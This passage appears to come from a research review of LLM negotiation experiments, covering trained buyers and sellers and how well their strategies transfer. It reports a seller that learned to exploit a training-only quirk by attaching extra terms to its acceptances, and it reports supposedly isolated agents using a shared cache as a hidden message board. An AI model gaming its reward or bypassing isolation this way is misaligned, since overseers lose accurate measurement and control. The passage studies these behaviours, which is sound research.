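Like the inverting GPT-3.5 model, the seller at ten times the rate also picked up a habit in its formal actions. The training software applied any terms that a seller attached to its acceptance, so a seller could close on terms the buyer had never offered. The test software ignored such terms, so attaching them could earn points only in training. This seller attached them to 56% of its closing acceptances, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers.

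### The cologne buyer and a tougher seller

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained earned an average reward of 0.77 from the model it had trained against. It earned 0.41 from a GPT-5.4 seller it had not trained against, and its agreement rate fell from 92% to 75%. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the strategy transfers, because the trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as any other buyer they tried.

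Little can be inferred about the buyer's language from the drop alone, because every buyer earned less when GPT-5.4 was the seller. GPT-5.4 as a buyer earned 0.40 from the training seller and 0.18 from a GPT-5.4 seller, so it kept 45% of its reward. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 38%, Kimi K2 kept 31%, and the trained buyer kept 53%.

The buyer's reward fell to 0.50 when Liu and colleagues told the training seller to be insulting, and to 0.12 when they gave it the stubborn instruction described earlier. The seller's parameters were the same in all these games, so a tougher seller can lower the buyer's reward even if it understands English in the same way.

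The added gap of 0.07 in the first table has a standard error of about 0.04, so it could be close to zero. The gap also depends on a figure that may be wrong. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the paper reports 0.408 for both the trained buyer's reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals, and the two figures match to four decimal places in the appendix. Under the paper's definitions, they can't be equal when a quarter of the games end without a deal and give the buyer no reward.

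If 0.408 is the reward, the buyer's share of the surplus in its deals was about 54%. If 0.408 is the share, the reward was about 0.31 and the added gap grows to 0.17. The same coincidence appears in the row for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. The buyers rank in the same order under either reading, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The untrained buyer is an awkward baseline here too, because it went over budget, and so took the maximum penalty, in 32% of its games against the GPT-5.4 seller, compared with 10% against the training seller. Much of what training carried over to the new seller was therefore the habit of staying within budget. GPT-5.4 never went over budget as a buyer, and the trained buyer's lead over it shrank from 0.36 with the training seller to 0.23 with the new one, so a good part of the trained buyer's skill depended on which seller it faced.

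### Shared habits without any training

Even when their parameters stay fixed, partners can also develop habits that outsiders don't share. In *SCARCE*, coding agents work on separate programming tasks under private deadlines and negotiate for time on one shared machine. Before each slot, every agent states the queue position it wants, how long it needs and what it will bid. The agents can then message each other privately before each votes on the final order.

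Across more than 1,500 recorded runs with eight models, agents made rules and commitments that outlasted the round they arose in. One agent described a "standing reciprocity agreement" with another. A different agent justified its place in the queue with the phrase "same discipline as always". A newcomer would understand the words but not know what the discipline was. This resembles pragmatic drift, since the message depends on a history that only some of the agents share.

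The drift measurements described earlier covered only the agents' private reasoning, so they don't rule out a change in the messages the agents sent each other.

*SCARCE* also describes an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, used a shared software cache as a message board. They invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared files. An outsider could guess roughly what HOLD meant, but not which rules the group had attached to it.

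The standing arrangements in *SCARCE* depended on memory that agents carried between tasks, and they appeared mainly in newer frontier models. Researchers can distinguish such habits from the effects of reward training by erasing the memory. If a habit then disappears, it came from the agents' shared history, whereas a habit that training has written into the parameters will persist in the next conversation, even with a partner who has never seen it.
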